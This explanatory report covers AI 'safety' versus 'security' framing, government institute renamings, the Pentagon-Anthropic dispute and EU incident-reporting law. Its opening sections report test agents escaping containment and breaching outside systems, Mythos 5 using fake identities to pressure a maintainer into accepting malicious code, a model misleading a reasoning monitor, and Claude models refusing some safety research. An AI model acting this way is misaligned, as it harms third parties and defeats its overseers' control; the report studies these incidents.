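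The alignment research came before the change of label, so the new label cannot have caused it. Before the change, Anthropic had also set out several remedies in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026): better monitoring, stronger isolation for its tests and stricter requirements for outside partners. These are largely security measures, and Anthropic kept them after it reclassified the incidents as misalignment.

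Anthropic's first search missed another case. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also acted against an outside system, and staff discovered this only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then expanded its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The request for an outside inquiry therefore improved the company's own investigation before METR reached any conclusions.

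METR's agreement with Anthropic runs for at least eight weeks, compared with its six days at OpenAI, and lets employees share confidential information. These terms could make it easier to find out what staff knew and when.

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the three main incidents. The filters that normally block hacking requests would have stopped all three. New monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have caught two but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was in danger. OpenAI's alarm rules depend partly on monitors that read reasoning, so they could have the same weakness, although those monitors also look at actions, which may make them harder to mislead.

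### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos 5

UK AISI's case also began with a security alert, on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a research system. The people running the test began reviewing the agent's work within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code for a real open-source project. The institute declared a security incident and stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*.

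Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 created fake identities online and used them to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm. It acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented a worse result.

The institute had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. It had not told them to avoid deceiving people, because it assumed models with alignment training would not need the instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. The mistake cannot fully explain the behavior, since the agent sometimes behaved the same way with correct instructions.

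UK AISI examined the incident first as a security problem and then as an alignment problem. The security examination led to monitoring that can stop a running test and to tighter control of internet access. In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) presented alignment as part of the problem, in addition to the need for secure tests. The institute had dropped "Safety" from its name in 2025 but still had alignment researchers who could do the alignment examination.

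In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the test. They simulated the situation just before the attack. The model had a summary of its earlier work, into which they inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

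After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the rules. But it still attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 samples. Five of the six other models compared also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people.

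Given these results, an innocent mistake is unlikely to explain the whole incident. A model that had only confused a real person with a fictional one should have stopped once it could tell them apart. The researchers suggest that alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model.

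An unavoidable weakness of the experiment is that the new targets really were simulated, so a model that suspected this might have attacked because it thought nobody would get hurt. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised the simulation too often. Rules about permitted targets would also normally come from a user or developer, so the three attacks after an explicit warning do not show how often Mythos 5 would disobey a direct instruction.

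Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on the same day as the institute's analysis, reported unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. Researchers from the two organisations had shared transcripts and discussed their findings, but each organisation published its own conclusions.

Järviniemi and colleagues disagreed with Anthropic about why newer Claude models attacked less often, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). In its September analysis of the earlier incidents, Anthropic had suggested that changes in training reduced biased reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues thought that a greater awareness of being tested might partly explain the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. If that awareness is the main reason, the better results are a poor guide to what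 the models will do in real work.

UK AISI also turned the incident into a test for new models. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes how the institute examined Astra before its public release. Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. A security emergency thus led the institute to test models' tendency to misbehave, alongside its tests of how well they can hack.

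| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the agents reached the internet | They got past restrictions | A setup mistake left it open | The institute allowed it |
| What first exposed the problem | Security alerts | A search of old transcripts | A security alert |
| First public description | Security incident | Closer to operational failure | Security incident |
| Who studied the behaviour | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | Anthropic, with a METR inquiry to follow | UK AISI and Anthropic |

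### Better containment or better training?

Some commentators saw the incidents mainly as careless testing. The consultancy Forrester titled its article on the Hugging Face breach *An AI Security Facepalm* and argued that leaders could no longer treat model testing as low-risk. Willison (2026), who writes about software, said UK AISI had accidentally attacked companies while running models with their safety filters off, a description that puts the responsibility on the people who set up the test.

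The Anthropic and UK AISI cases support this view, because neither organisation needed to solve alignment to prevent these attacks. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. UK AISI admits that it did not reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models became more capable.

OpenAI's case differs from the others because its agents got past restrictions meant to contain them. Staff closed one route in early July, and the agents found another within days. This supports the alignment researchers' argument that if training rewards a model for getting round obstacles, the model may just find another flaw after each repair. OpenAI's evidence that such behaviour increased during training strengthens the argument.

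Still, the containment could have been better. OpenAI resumed the tests with Artifactory still in place, although agents had recently controlled it, and removed it from that research environment only after the breach. A well-isolated test might therefore have contained the agents, even though the July repairs failed.

The two sides agree more about remedies than about blame. Järviniemi and colleagues call stronger test environments essential, and UK AISI wants them to prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. Anthropic wants a model to behave properly even when the other protections fail. None of them proposes replacing containment with better training.

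They are more likely to disagree about how much containment can achieve outside a test. A laboratory can cut a hacking test off from the internet and accept less realism, but the office assistant has to send email to do its job.

Anthropic thinks similar attacks are unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to hack anything and the usual safeguards are on. This is plausible, since every incident it found came from a hacking test. But Anthropic's checks before release had not detected misalignment this severe, which is a good reason not to rely on the models' behaviour alone.

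## Why did governments move from AI safety to AI security?

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That June, the US government turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials in both countries wanted these bodies to focus on national security threats and to support economic growth. The British institute kept studying misaligned models, but its remit no longer included bias. In 2026 the Pentagon went much further and treated an AI company's own safety limits as a security risk.

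Days before the British announcement, Britain and the United States had refused to sign a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris. Britain objected partly because the text did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*. US Vice President JD Vance warned against over-regulation. Little of the summit dealt with safety or security. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes organisations presenting work on security threats and companies' safety frameworks in hotels around the city instead.

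### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, announced the new name on 14 February at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also introduced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The team's work would include how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre.

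The government excluded bias and freedom of speech from UK AISI's focus. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that his department was dealing with both elsewhere. His examples were the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias, and work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that organisations adopt AI safely and responsibly. Neither obviously replaces a team that tests the most advanced models. If a new model tended to rank job applicants by ethnicity, UK AISI would not be looking for this, and Kyle named nobody else who would test for it before the model's release.

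Kyle's exclusion of bias was explicit, like the exclusion in the National Science Foundation's call for proposals, so it did not require the word "security". He could have excluded bias from the institute's work even if its name had still included "safety".

Kyle also insisted that the institute's work would not change. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in the press release that the institute had focused on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle said in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities it had always had.

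The British government described the change inconsistently. According to the press release, national security and protection from crime would "become founding principles" of its AI policy from that day, but according to the written statement they would "continue to be a driving principle". When it launched the institute in November 2023, the government promised to explore risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. The claim of continuity is convincing for weapons and cyberattacks but not for bias, which was part of the original promise.

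Loss of control remained part of the remit. In both the letter and the statement, Kyle cited a warning from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem when a model misbehaves without an attacker, but Kyle seems to have used "security" for any AI risk serious enough to threaten the country, whether or not an attacker was involved.

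### America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The American institute's new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists the centre's tasks, which include:

- making voluntary agreements with AI developers and testing models for abilities that may threaten national security;
- helping to write guidelines and voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
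- checking foreign adversaries' AI systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour;
- guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. In the same statement he promised that AI systems would remain secure by national security standards, so he was objecting to the restrictions, not the national security mission.

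The announcement uses the word "safety" only in the institute's old name. As with Meta's Llama 2 report, that wording is weak evidence of what the staff test. The instruction to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" is better evidence. In June 2025 an official could have argued that nobody had demonstrated a serious case of an AI system escaping its developer's control. That argument became much harder after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

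Observers disagreed about how much had changed. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competitiveness.

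There is evidence for both interpretations. CAISI stayed inside the standards agency NIST and kept testing models. In June 2026, for example, it confirmed that Anthropic's new filter blocked the jailbreak reported for Claude Fable 5. But opposing foreign regulation is an unusual job for a body that tests products, which supports Carvao's view that the government's priorities had changed.

### What UK AISI did under its new name

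In July 2025, five months after the renaming, UK AISI announced the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. The fund suggests that the institute was not abandoning safety research.

It also tested models for misalignment. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined whether models would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. In these tests, a model worked as a research assistant inside an imaginary AI company. Another model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. The researchers varied four features of each task:

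- the goal of the research, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself;
- the work involved, such as writing training data or choosing a monitor;
- whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model;
- whether the assistant worked alone or with a user.

The assistant could sabotage a task by deliberately doing it badly. An AI grader flagged some possible cases, but people reviewed a sample and found only false alarms. The researchers found no sabotage by any of the four models, GPT-5 and three versions of Claude. However, two of the Claude models often refused to help, for example when the research would have reduced models' autonomy.

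These results are reassuring but limited. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases even without extended reasoning, compared with 12.7% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Souly and colleagues also warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Nobody attacks the model in these tests, so this is a classic safety subject, but it also fits a broad idea of security that treats AI models as possible insider risks. The researchers worried about sabotage of "safety, security and alignment research". Work on misalignment may have continued after the renaming partly because officials could describe it as either a safety or a security issue, which is much harder to do with a biased hiring tool.

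Records of partners and staff show that the institute added to its existing work more than it replaced it. Kyle described the collaboration with the defence laboratory as existing work that would continue, and the main new partner was the Home Office. None of the three British documents gives the size of the institute's staff or budget, so they cannot show whether the criminal misuse team received new money or took people from other work. The institute still had enough alignment specialists in 2026 to investigate its own incident with Claude Mythos 5.

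Some security specialists had expected little to change. In Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say*, Dane Sherrets of HackerOne said that some British safety work, such as preventing AI-made images of child sexual abuse, appeared to be continuing. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, doubted that the old policies had achieved much. But he warned against treating bias and harmful content as separate problems for someone else to handle. His company sells security, so he had no obvious commercial reason to defend a broad definition of safety.

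### The case for a narrower remit

Kyle's main argument was economic. He wanted AI to make the country richer, and he told Parliament that this would be impossible unless the government reduced the risks. He also wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such an institute, though he cited no survey.

A narrower remit may also make it easier to get access to models. UK AISI's work depends on partnerships with the companies that develop them. A company might let a government body check whether its model can help build a weapon, but be less willing to let it judge the model's political opinions. On the day of the renaming, the government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic about using AI in public services, and Anthropic's chief executive promised to keep working with the institute.

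The institute had already tested companies' models under its old name, so this does not prove that the new name improved access. Access also remained uneven. For their sabotage tests, Souly and colleagues could read the Claude models' full reasoning but not GPT-5's.

In the US, the strongest argument for moving from safety to security is probably that it won political support, since a government testing body that does less than its founders wanted is still more useful than one that has been closed. Sestito feared that people would come to see AI safety as censorship, and Lutnick's statement confirms that this was a real danger. In February 2025 Axios reported that the US institute might soon lose staff. By June it had a new name, a list of tasks and the public support of a cabinet secretary.

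After the move from safety to security, some AI failures no longer clearly belong to any part of government. National security officials have good reasons to care about weapons and cyberattacks, but a biased hiring tool threatens individual applicants rather than the state. Dividing the work is sensible if another department has the staff and authority to deal with such tools. If that department only funds research on remedies, nobody may be responsible for finding new cases.

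### Does national security language lower safety standards?

In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argued that talk of national security was weakening safety standards. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, begins with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped develop nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr thought experts should measure a technology's risks and society should decide how much risk to accept. He recommended an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

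Governments have not agreed on such limits for AI. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have used their own judgements instead, and have cited a supposed arms race with China to justify faster adoption. They think this lets technologists make decisions about acceptable deaths that belong to elected representatives and regulators.

They also object to how AI companies use the term "safety case". In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI companies use the term for claims like "this model will not cause a 'large-scale catastrophe'", without quantifying the claim or specifying where the model will be used. A military buyer who sees the term may assume that the model has met the safety-engineering standard.

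Engineers can state that standard precisely using Safety Integrity Levels, which specify how often a safeguard may fail when needed. The lowest level allows failure between 1% and 10% of the time, and the highest allows at most 0.01%. The office assistant's filter would barely reach the lowest level against accidental leaks and would not qualify for any level against the attacker.

Khlaaf and Myers West think the damage will spread from military systems to civilian ones, because standards in each area set precedents for the other. They quote Vance's claim that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants, though such plants depend on safety engineering. Khlaaf and Myers West partly blame this confusion on AI researchers, who made safety easier to dismiss by attaching the word to speculative dangers.

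The argument about vocabulary is persuasive, especially for a buyer who has to rely on a company's documents. But the spread to civilian standards is a forecast. A good test would be whether regulators of hospitals or power plants begin to accept AI companies' safety cases in place of traditional ones.

The critique also applies only partly to the British renaming. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise UK AISI for testing models' general abilities, because a model that does well on general tasks may still be unfit for a particular military job. But the institute already tested general abilities before it changed its name, and a buyer who used its results to approve a model for the battlefield would be making a mistake under either name.

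### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Khlaaf and Myers West mostly describe companies that want governments to adopt AI quickly. But in its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic argued that its model was not ready for some military uses, and the government called the company's limits on the model's use a threat to national security.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic had a security clearance for top secret work and an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself.

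In late 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI made possible. The reliability argument concerns safety in the engineers' sense, while the surveillance argument mainly concerns civil rights.

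On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. He was treating Claude as both essential and a danger to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. In a memorandum a few days later, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the problem had grown from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" into an unacceptable national security threat. He attributed the change to Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, and an executive's question about the use of Claude in a military operation, rather than to a newly discovered fault in the model.

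The Pentagon had a reasonable concern that a refusal Anthropic regards as a safety measure could leave soldiers without a tool in the middle of an operation. A security specialist would call this a loss of availability. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The military used separate models under a more permissive policy.

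Anthropic also could not change or switch off a model already running on military systems, and the Pentagon tested each version before using it. Michael's memorandum had warned of hidden "backdoors", but government lawyers later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

### Two courts, two definitions

The government acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the actions in different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* described a dispute over whether a private company or the Department of War, the administration's name for the Pentagon, should decide what AI could safely do.

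On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures, as reported in CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*. The law at issue, section 3252, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She also noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company after calling it a threat, and that government agencies later discussed working with it on its Mythos model.

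A federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld the designation under a 2018 law. The law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to deny its use. The majority accepted that Anthropic had good intentions but held that the law's definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

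| | California, August | Washington, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does a bad motive matter? | Yes, because the law concerns sabotage and subversion | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The rulings differ less on the definition of a supply chain risk than their results suggest, since the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. They differ more on the government's motive, because Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and the D.C. Circuit did not.

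The two laws also show why a definition can matter more than a label. Section 3252 requires an adversary, much like the engineers' distinction by cause. The majority read the 2018 law as requiring only that somebody could interfere with what the product does. Almost any developer that trains a model to refuse harmful requests could meet that description. An agency head must also find that an exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the majority let Hegseth make "a clean break" without examining every possible use of Claude.

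Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought that "manipulate" should cover only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because it appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her interpretation better separates an honest disagreement over a contract from a hidden attack, while the majority's better suits a buyer who cares only about whether the product will work.

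The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). It argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

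As of 20 November, the full court had not yet decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon might not go back to using Claude. Lin's ruling leaves the department free to choose another supplier. Officials said in June that they had finished about two-thirds of the move away from Anthropic, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

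### Securitisation theory

International relations scholars have a theory about what happens when leaders call something a security issue. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They call the process securitisation, and it has four elements:

- A speaker, usually someone with authority, presents an issue as a threat to survival.
- The speaker names a threatened object, such as a state, a people or a way of life.
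- An audience whose support the speaker needs accepts the claim.
- Exceptional measures then become acceptable, such as secrecy or powers that skip the usual procedures.

A speech is only an attempt at securitisation, which Buzan and colleagues call a "securitising move", and the attempt succeeds when the audience accepts it. The theory cannot be used to tell whether the threat is real, since a government can exaggerate a small danger or ignore a large one.

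| | UK renaming | US renaming | Pentagon designation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Kyle | Lutnick | Trump and Hegseth |
| Threatened object | Citizens, institutions and way of life | National and economic security | Troops and national security |
| Audience | Little evidence of its opinion | Some outside support | Agencies obeyed; courts disagreed |
| Exceptional measures | None | None | A ban across government and exclusion without advance notice |

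The British renaming only partly fits the theory. It has a speaker, Kyle, and a threatened object, since he spoke of people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". That is close to a claim about survival, but he used it to justify a research team and some partnerships, which a government can set up by ordinary means. The theory explains the American renaming even less well, because Lutnick promised companies fewer restrictions and voluntary tests. A simpler explanation is that both governments wanted to promote the AI industry.

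The Pentagon's designation fits much better. Trump said that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk. Hegseth then used a provision for urgent threats in the 2018 law to exclude the company before it could respond. Congress had already written this exception into the law, so Hegseth only had to make a formal finding that an urgent threat existed, without persuading anyone to create a new exception.

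It is harder to tell whether the audience was persuaded. Federal agencies began to drop Claude within hours, but they answer to the president and may have complied without agreeing. If the courts count as part of the audience, the attempt succeeded in Washington and failed in California, where Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check".

### Declarations that use both words

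Governments can use both words. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, along with ten companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents.

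Naming both objectives, as Qi and colleagues recommended, makes it harder for a signatory to argue that accidents or attacks fall outside the agreement. But the Paris Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it, so its promise to share alerts does not bind several of the most important developers or the two countries where most of them are based.

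## Which legal duties follow from each label?

The Paris Call is voluntary, but several laws oblige companies to protect AI systems and report failures. Calling a failure a safety or security issue is rarely enough to bring it under one of these laws. A company's duty usually depends on how the law defines the harm, the person who caused it or the model's stage of development. The laws also use the two words inconsistently. California, for example, counts some thefts of a model as a "safety incident".

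### Accidents and attacks in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has strict rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, assesses credit or helps run critical infrastructure. An ordinary AI office assistant is not high-risk, but it could become high-risk if a company used it to rank applicants.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Cybersecurity means resilience to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does, for example by poisoning its training data. This is close to the distinction engineers make between accidents and attacks. But a provider has to meet both requirements, so it gains little by relabelling a failure.

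Even so, version (c) of the office assistant's failure is hard to classify. An employee with a valid login who persuades the assistant to do something it had refused to do may not count as an unauthorised third party. A lawyer might put the jailbreak under robustness instead, because that part of the article mentions errors that arise when people interact with a system.

If a high-risk AI system also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software, meeting that law's essential requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The provider still has to demonstrate accuracy and robustness separately.

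Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its provider must:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and reduce such risks across the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
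- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Adversarial testing is part of risk evaluation under the law, while the cybersecurity duty covers protecting the model itself. Work on jailbreaks therefore falls mostly outside the part of the law that mentions security, as it does in the companies' own frameworks.

### What is a serious incident?

The AI Act defines a serious incident by its result. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

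- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition does not mention intent, so an attack and an accident with the same result are equally reportable. It also does not mention break-ins or stolen data, so a security breach counts only if it leads to one of the listed harms.

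Bias could also trigger a legal duty to report in the EU. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that the Commission would require reports about fundamental rights only when the interference is significant and on a large scale. Its examples include discriminatory recruitment software and credit scoring that excludes people whose names come from certain regions. The duty could therefore cover the biased hiring tool that Microsoft would leave unrated and that UK AISI would not look for.

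That guidance concerns Article 73, which covers high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems. For uses such as hiring, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest.

### Deadlines in the Code of Practice

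For general-purpose models, Article 55 doesn't specify how quickly "without undue delay" is. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives deadlines. Companies can voluntarily sign the Code to help show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so. Under its Safety and Security chapter, signatories must report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules for these models, and where applicable to national authorities.

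| Result of the incident | General-purpose models, under the Code | High-risk systems, under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate category |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

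Classifying an incident as a security breach can shorten the reporting deadline. If a model damages another company's data, the developer has 15 days to report it as serious harm to property, but only five if it recognises a serious cybersecurity breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not include cybersecurity breaches as a category, so a company that had not signed the Code could argue that the law does not require it to report a breach that caused none of the four listed harms.

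Under the Code, it doesn't matter who carried out the breach. The Code includes the "(self-)exfiltration of model weights", which covers both a thief who copies a model and a model that copies itself. Its definition of insider threats includes AI models, disgruntled employees and industrial spies, as well as accidental leaks of a model. Pistillo and colleagues wanted the US government to widen its insider rules similarly.

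The reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved or considers it reasonably likely. OpenAI matched the stolen Hugging Face credentials on 20 July, which would put the deadline at 25 July if the Code applied to the test. But responders had found on 5 July that agents controlled a package store on OpenAI's own network. If that was already a serious cybersecurity breach, OpenAI would have had to report by 10 July. The Code doesn't define how bad a breach must be to count as serious.

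The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model and the company's response, as far as the company knows them. The root cause analysis can follow in later reports, which are due at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident. A final report is due within 60 days after that. For version (d), the warning would not have to wait for researchers to find out why the assistant sent the file.

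Under the Code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing. This partly addresses the fear Barton-Cooper and Gleave described, that a written record could help somebody sue. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this principle with the treatment of personal data breach reports, which do not automatically lead to penalties. It doubts whether the principle will hold in practice. A claimant could still try to use the facts in a report.

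### Who reports a cyberattack in the EU?

Other EU laws require organisations to report security incidents whether or not AI was involved. NIS2, a directive from 2022, applies to medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, and to some smaller ones. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to manufacturers, whose reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data.

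| | NIS2 | Cyber Resilience Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Organisations in sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing | The manufacturer of a digital product | The organisation that decides how to use the data |
| What they report | Incidents that could severely disrupt services or cause considerable damage | Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents | Breaches of personal data, unless they are unlikely to put people at risk |
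| To whom | The national incident response team or another national authority | The national incident response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The data protection authority |
| First deadline | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | 24 hours for a warning, 72 for a fuller report | 72 hours |
| Final report | One month after the 72-hour report | 14 days after a fix is available, or one month after the 72-hour report on an incident | No fixed deadline |

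These deadlines are much shorter than the Code's and apply to different organisations. If an AI agent broke into a European cloud company, the cloud company would have 24 hours to send a warning under NIS2. The agent's developer would have five days under the Code, from when it learned of its model's involvement. The cloud company might also learn of the break-in first, as Hugging Face did in July.

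Under NIS2, an organisation must say in its first warning whether it suspects a malicious or unlawful act, but it must also report serious accidents. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental disclosure, so an email sent to the wrong person can count as a breach.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer's duty to report can depend on intent. A manufacturer must report a vulnerability as "actively exploited" if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. It isn't clear whether an AI agent counts as a malicious actor if nobody told it to attack. JFrog could face this question if an agent used another flaw in Artifactory today. It could avoid the question if the event were also a severe incident, which manufacturers must report based on the effect on the product's security.

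One event can fall under several of these laws. A&O Shearman notes that the AI Act has provisions to reduce duplicate reports. For some high-risk systems whose providers already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws, Article 73 requires reports only about infringements of fundamental rights. In those cases the older laws cover accidents and attacks, and the AI Act adds harms such as discrimination. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed a single website where companies could file reports under NIS2, the GDPR and some other laws, which would reduce paperwork, but the laws' definitions would still differ.

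### Safe and secure in NIST's framework

NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists "safe" and "secure and resilient" separately among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A safe system should not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A secure system maintains confidentiality, integrity and availability by preventing unauthorised access and use. A resilient system can withstand unexpected events or changes.

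Qi and colleagues point out that NIST also recommends learning from fields such as transport and healthcare for safety, but refers readers to its own Cybersecurity Framework for security. A safety team assigned version (d) might therefore start from hazard analysis, and a security team from access controls.

NIST's framework is voluntary, so companies may use both sources, and NIST cannot punish them for using neither. Other laws can still give the framework legal effect. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through internal review and substantially follows NIST's guidance for generative AI. The defence depends on following the guidance as a whole, so the company doesn't have to decide whether the violation concerned safety or security.

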